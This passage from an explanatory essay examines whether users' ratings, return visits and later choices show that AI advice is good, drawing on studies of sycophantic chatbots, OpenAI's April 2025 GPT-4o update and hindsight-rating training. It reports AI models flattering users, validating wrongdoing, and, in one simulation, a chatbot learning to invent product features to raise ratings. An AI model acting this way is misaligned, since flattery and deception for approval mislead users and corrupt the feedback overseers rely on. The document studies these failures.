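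Written advice is easier to study than therapy in one way, because two advisers can answer the same message and researchers can then assign their replies at random. A therapy session develops in response to the client, so researchers can't repeat it with a different therapist.

Judges that screen advice for harm could also fail as the therapists did when they tried to predict deterioration. When harm is rare, a judge can miss nearly all of it and still have high overall accuracy. An alarm system like Lambert's could catch some of the missed harm, but it would be hard to build for written advice because it needs repeated scores from each person and a large group of similar cases for comparison.

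The questionnaires often won't suit the person's question. Someone deciding whether to take a job offer may have few symptoms before or after the decision, so a measure of distress could miss most of what matters to them. Recording their goals beforehand would be more relevant, though goals can change too. Advice can also cause response shift, as therapy can. If a reply persuades someone that their partner has always held them back, they may rate the relationship much lower a month later even if the partner's behaviour hasn't changed.

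## Users' later choices as evidence

Researchers could look at what people choose to do after receiving advice, instead of giving them questionnaires. Economists call inferring people's preferences from their choices "revealed preference". If users keep choosing the kind of reply that a judge scores highly, that might be evidence that the judge is right.

### Five choices after the advice

Suppose the person with the job offer reads the reply that advises delaying. Several choices they make over the next year could be evidence of whether the judge was right to prefer that reply.

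| Choice | What it would suggest | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the reply, for example with a thumbs-up | The person liked the advice on first reading | The reply was pleasant, or told them what they hoped to hear |
| Following it, for example by asking the employer about remote work | They found the advice convincing and practical | They had planned to ask anyway |
| Returning to the same adviser with another question | They expect more useful advice | Habit, convenience, or a problem that the first reply made worse |
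| Sticking with the resulting decision | They prefer their life now to the options still open | The job has gone to someone else |
| Endorsing the advice in hindsight | Knowing what happened, they think the advice was good | They were lucky, or have talked themselves into it |

Chatbot companies can collect millions of thumbs-up ratings within hours, but users give these ratings before they know how the advice turned out. Users' later judgments are better informed, but collecting them requires waiting a year and then persuading people to answer a survey.

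Return visits are especially hard to interpret. Someone who got good advice about the job might have no reason to come back, while someone whose partner is furious about the decision might come back every night. Following advice is also ambiguous evidence of its quality, since about three-quarters of the people in the UK trial followed the advice they got, with no lasting benefit to their well-being.

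### The case for trusting people's choices

People know things about their own lives that a judge can't learn from a few paragraphs, such as how lonely they were the last time their partner was away. They also have to live with the results of a bad decision, which gives them a reason to be careful that a paid rater doesn't have. Researchers who use people's later choices as evidence also don't need to list what makes a life go well or adopt a theory of healthy personality. If a panel of counsellors prefers one adviser, but people who have tried both keep going back to the other, anyone who sides with the panel should be able to explain what those people are missing.

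People's later choices are strong evidence about coffee, because someone who has bought the same brand for years has probably tried others and knows how each one tastes. They are weaker evidence about advice, because using them this way depends on four assumptions that often fail.

Users' later choices are reliable evidence only if users know what they are choosing and their preferences are stable. Someone who approves of a reply may not have noticed that it accepts their side of the story without question. Lay raters often missed this. If moving changes what someone cares about, as in Paul's argument about transformative experiences, their choices before and after the move reveal different preferences.

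The user must also have had real alternatives. Someone who consults a chatbot because they can't afford a counsellor has shown only that they prefer the chatbot to whatever else was available. Finally, the adviser must not have created the preference behind the choice. If a chatbot spends a month persuading someone that careers matter more than relationships, their decision to take the job is poor evidence that the chatbot advised them well.

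### How more use can mean less benefit

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) present a mathematical model of people who use online platforms more than they would like. They introduce it with the example of a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, so it is unclear whether the host should refill it. They had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but the model can also describe someone who asks a chatbot about a job offer and then keeps chatting.

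In the model, each user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. While the reflective side is interested, each reply is worth v on average. Reading a reply also uses up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. After each reply, the reflective side stays interested with probability q. The impulsive side wants one more reply with probability p, and whenever it does, the user reads on regardless of what the reflective side wants. Once the reflective side has lost interest, every further reply costs W and is worth nothing. If the user visits at all, this gives

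expected number of replies = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the chatbot doesn't appeal to the user's impulsive side, so p is 0. The company then tries some changes.

| Version of the chatbot | Replies read | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.89, p = 0) | 9 | 9 |
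| Harder to put down (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to put down (q = 0.8, p = 0.83) | 10 | 0 |

Two of the changes raise use from five replies to nine, but one nearly doubles the user's welfare and the other removes most of it. A company that saw only conversation length could not tell them apart. If p rises any further, the user's reflective side expects a visit to do more harm than good, so the user stays away and use drops from ten replies to none. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

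Content that is hard to put down may also be more valuable, so a stronger pull isn't always bad. If v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, welfare peaks at about 6.5 when p is 0.55. But use keeps rising until p is about 0.90, where the user reads 14.5 replies and gains nothing. A company that maximised use would go well past the best point for its users, even if it wanted to help them.

The model shows that use and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. It also makes the philosophical assumption that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones, yet someone might be glad that they stayed up talking when they had meant to go to bed.

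In the model, the decision to visit is better evidence than the length of the visit, because the reflective side makes that decision and correctly predicts what the visit will be worth. Return visits would therefore be a fairly good sign for a judge if users could tell how a conversation affects them, but experiments with flattering advice suggest that they often can't.

### Affirming replies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 AI models with people responding to similar questions. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One comparison used 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate of affirmation was 0% by definition, while the models' rate was 51%. Because a relative increase from 0% can't be calculated, the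 49% figure seems to be a difference in percentage points. The rates exclude replies that took no clear side, which were the majority of replies to general requests for advice.

Cheng and colleagues tested how affirmation affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a conflict in which the Reddit community had blamed them, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real past conflict of their own with an affirming or a critical chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after affirmation than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

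| | Imagined conflicts (two experiments) | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 and +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 and +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Intention to return for similar questions | +0.83 and +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

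People preferred and trusted the replies that made them less willing to apologise. Many described the affirming chatbot as objective or fair, so they don't seem to have knowingly chosen comfort over honesty. Participants who were told that a human had written the reply rated it more highly than those who thought it came from an AI, but it had no more influence on their view of the conflict. So users' trust in an adviser may be a poor guide even to how much the adviser affects them.

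In the imagined conflicts, being less willing to apologise looks like a mistake, at least by the Reddit community's standards. This is less clear in the experiment with real conflicts, because nobody established who was in the wrong, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so part of the difference could come from criticism making people more apologetic and less fond of the chatbot. Finally, the experiments measured participants' stated intention to return, rather than whether they actually returned.

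A judge validated against users' approval or their intention to return would score better if it preferred flattery. *When AI Gives Advice*, for example, asked raters whether they would seek advice from the same source again, and treated the answer as a sign of quality. GPT-4o scored higher than the newer GPT-5 on this question, although the raters also found GPT-4o slightly more eager to please.

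### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had the same problem on a much larger scale. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

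The update included several changes, among them a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company did not isolate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

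The tests before release relied on users' choices too. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which of two replies they preferred, and how much they used it. The results were good, and so were those of most automatic evaluations, but no automatic evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

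User feedback can still be useful. It was among the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after the release, when the company realised that something was wrong. OpenAI also says a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. Complaints may therefore be more useful than praise for checking a judge. If a judge gives high scores to replies that many users reject, someone should find out why, whereas agreement between high scores and user approval could just mean that the judge and the users both favour flattery.

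### Two weeks without AI assistants

People who use a chatbot every day have presumably decided that it is worth their time. Researchers can test whether they are right by taking the chatbot away from some of them at random. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. One group gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites.

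The group that stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the other group. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. Some described asking relatives or colleagues for help that they would normally have got from AI. Two weeks after the ban ended, 442 people answered another survey, and the difference in loneliness among them was 0.16 standard deviations.

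This is good evidence that people can keep using something that makes them a little lonelier. They may not have noticed the effect, because most of them used ChatGPT mainly for work and practical tasks, and it is hard to notice that a conversation with a colleague didn't happen. A judge of advice therefore can't treat frequent use as proof that the advice is good for people in every respect. The person with the job offer who discusses it with a chatbot every evening may be discussing it less with their partner.

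But the experiment did not show that people would be better off without AI. The ban had no detectable effect on participants' emotional state or on broader measures of well-being, and participants may have valued AI's help with their work more than they minded being slightly lonelier. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who valued it more and might have lost more by stopping.

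The effect is also small, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the ban ended, compared with 14% of the two-week group, probably because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus. An analysis that adjusted for the difference in dropout gave similar results. More importantly for judges, only about 3% of participants' conversations were about relationships or personal reflection, and the experiment did not compare good advice with bad. A judge could be excellent at choosing between replies even if people would be better off using the chatbot less often.

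The follow-up survey came close to a fairer test of revealed preference, because people in the two-week group had now tried living without AI and could choose again whether to use it. They reported using it substantially less than the other group did. Usage records from the 326 people who shared them also showed less use in the two-week group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much less that group actually used AI.

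### When advice changes what people want from advisers

An adviser can also shape the preferences that a researcher later counts as evidence. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed their relationships with an AI model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The model had no information about people in one group, a memory of earlier conversations with those in another, and a summary of a third group's answers to a long survey.

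In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the model over the five days, found it more competent and useful, and became more inclined to take its advice. Yet they did not find its replies any more appropriate on the fifth day than on the first. The simplest explanation is that people were getting used to the model rather than getting better advice. A company that saw people take more of its model's advice over the week might well conclude, probably wrongly, that the advice had improved.

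After five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Participants in two of the groups had become less comfortable asking people, but those whose model had the survey summary had not. If this continued for months, people might return to a chatbot partly because it had made the alternatives less appealing, and a researcher who counted return visits as evidence of good advice would be counting that effect in the chatbot's favor.

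This interpretation is tentative because every group talked to an AI. Answering surveys about relationships for five days, or thinking about difficult relationships, might have changed people's answers even without a chatbot. A comparison group that discussed the same topics with a human adviser, or wrote about them in a diary, would help test this.

### Asking people once they know the consequences

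If people choose badly because they don't yet know what will happen, an obvious fix is to ask them later. OpenAI moved in this direction after the GPT-4o episode. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it acknowledged having "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Developers can't wait a year for each rating, so in *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried simulating the consequences of advice. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers played by an LLM.

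1. A customer who wants a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see the full specifications.
2. The customer buys one of the products or none.
3. A model simulates what happens next, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
4. The customer rates the chatbot, and training makes highly rated replies more likely.

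The usual method skips the third step, so the rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can raise it by creating false hopes. A rating given with hindsight depends on the outcome, which the chatbot can't improve by exaggerating. In the simulations, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that products had features they lacked, so satisfaction rose while customers' results got worse.

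Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated the advice before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

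Hindsight ratings clearly separated a chatbot that misled people from one that did not, while immediate ratings could not separate the two. This suggests that a judge of advice should also be tested on how well it predicts people's later ratings of a reply.

Shopping is an unusually easy case, though, because anyone can check whether a television has 8K resolution. For the job offer, the simulator would have to predict how this couple would cope with a year apart. Liang and colleagues point out that a chatbot gains nothing by distorting a simulation that doesn't depend on what it said. That removes one source of error, but the simulation can still be wrong. If it predicted that nearly all couples who live apart will separate, training would teach the chatbot to advise against living apart, and the hindsight ratings would seem to confirm that advice.

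Even with real hindsight, people may never find out that the advice was bad. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, classified more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. They looked for conversations that risked distorting someone's beliefs or values, or leading them to act against their values, for example because Claude had declared a partner "toxic" or written a breakup message word for word. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

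Ratings were much lower where users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues often recognised such cases by the user's regret, so the low ratings are weak evidence that experience corrects people's ratings. Ratings stayed above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Most of these users still held the beliefs after acting on them, and some had lost money or relationships as a result. Someone who leaves their partner because Claude wrongly convinced them that the partner was manipulating them may be grateful for years. The researchers could see only single conversations, so they would have missed anyone who came to regret the advice later.

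People who do learn the consequences may still defend what they did. In a 1956 experiment, the psychologist Jack Brehm had women rate household products, choose one of two to keep, and rate the products again. They tended to rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Keith Chen and Jane Risen later pointed out that part of this pattern can appear even if nobody changes their mind, because first ratings contain random error and the choice gives further information about which product the person liked all along. How much people justify their choices is therefore less certain than the early experiments suggested, but someone who had left a partner for a job would probably feel some pressure to believe it was worth it.

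Randomly assigning the advice removes some of this bias. If people justify every decision to the same degree, endorsement rises in both groups and the better advice is still endorsed more often, though by a smaller margin. But people justify some decisions more than others. Suppose that 60% of people advised to delay and 50% of those advised to accept would endorse the advice if they felt no pressure to justify their decision. Accepting is harder to undo, so half of the dissatisfied people advised to accept persuade themselves that the advice was good, compared with a tenth of those advised to delay. Endorsement is now 75% for accepting and 64% for delaying, so a judge that correctly preferred the advice to delay appears to be wrong.

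Narrower questions give people less room to justify their decisions. A researcher could ask whether anything happened that the reply should have warned about, or what the person would now tell a friend with the same offer. The partner could answer the same questions and has less reason to defend someone else's decision.
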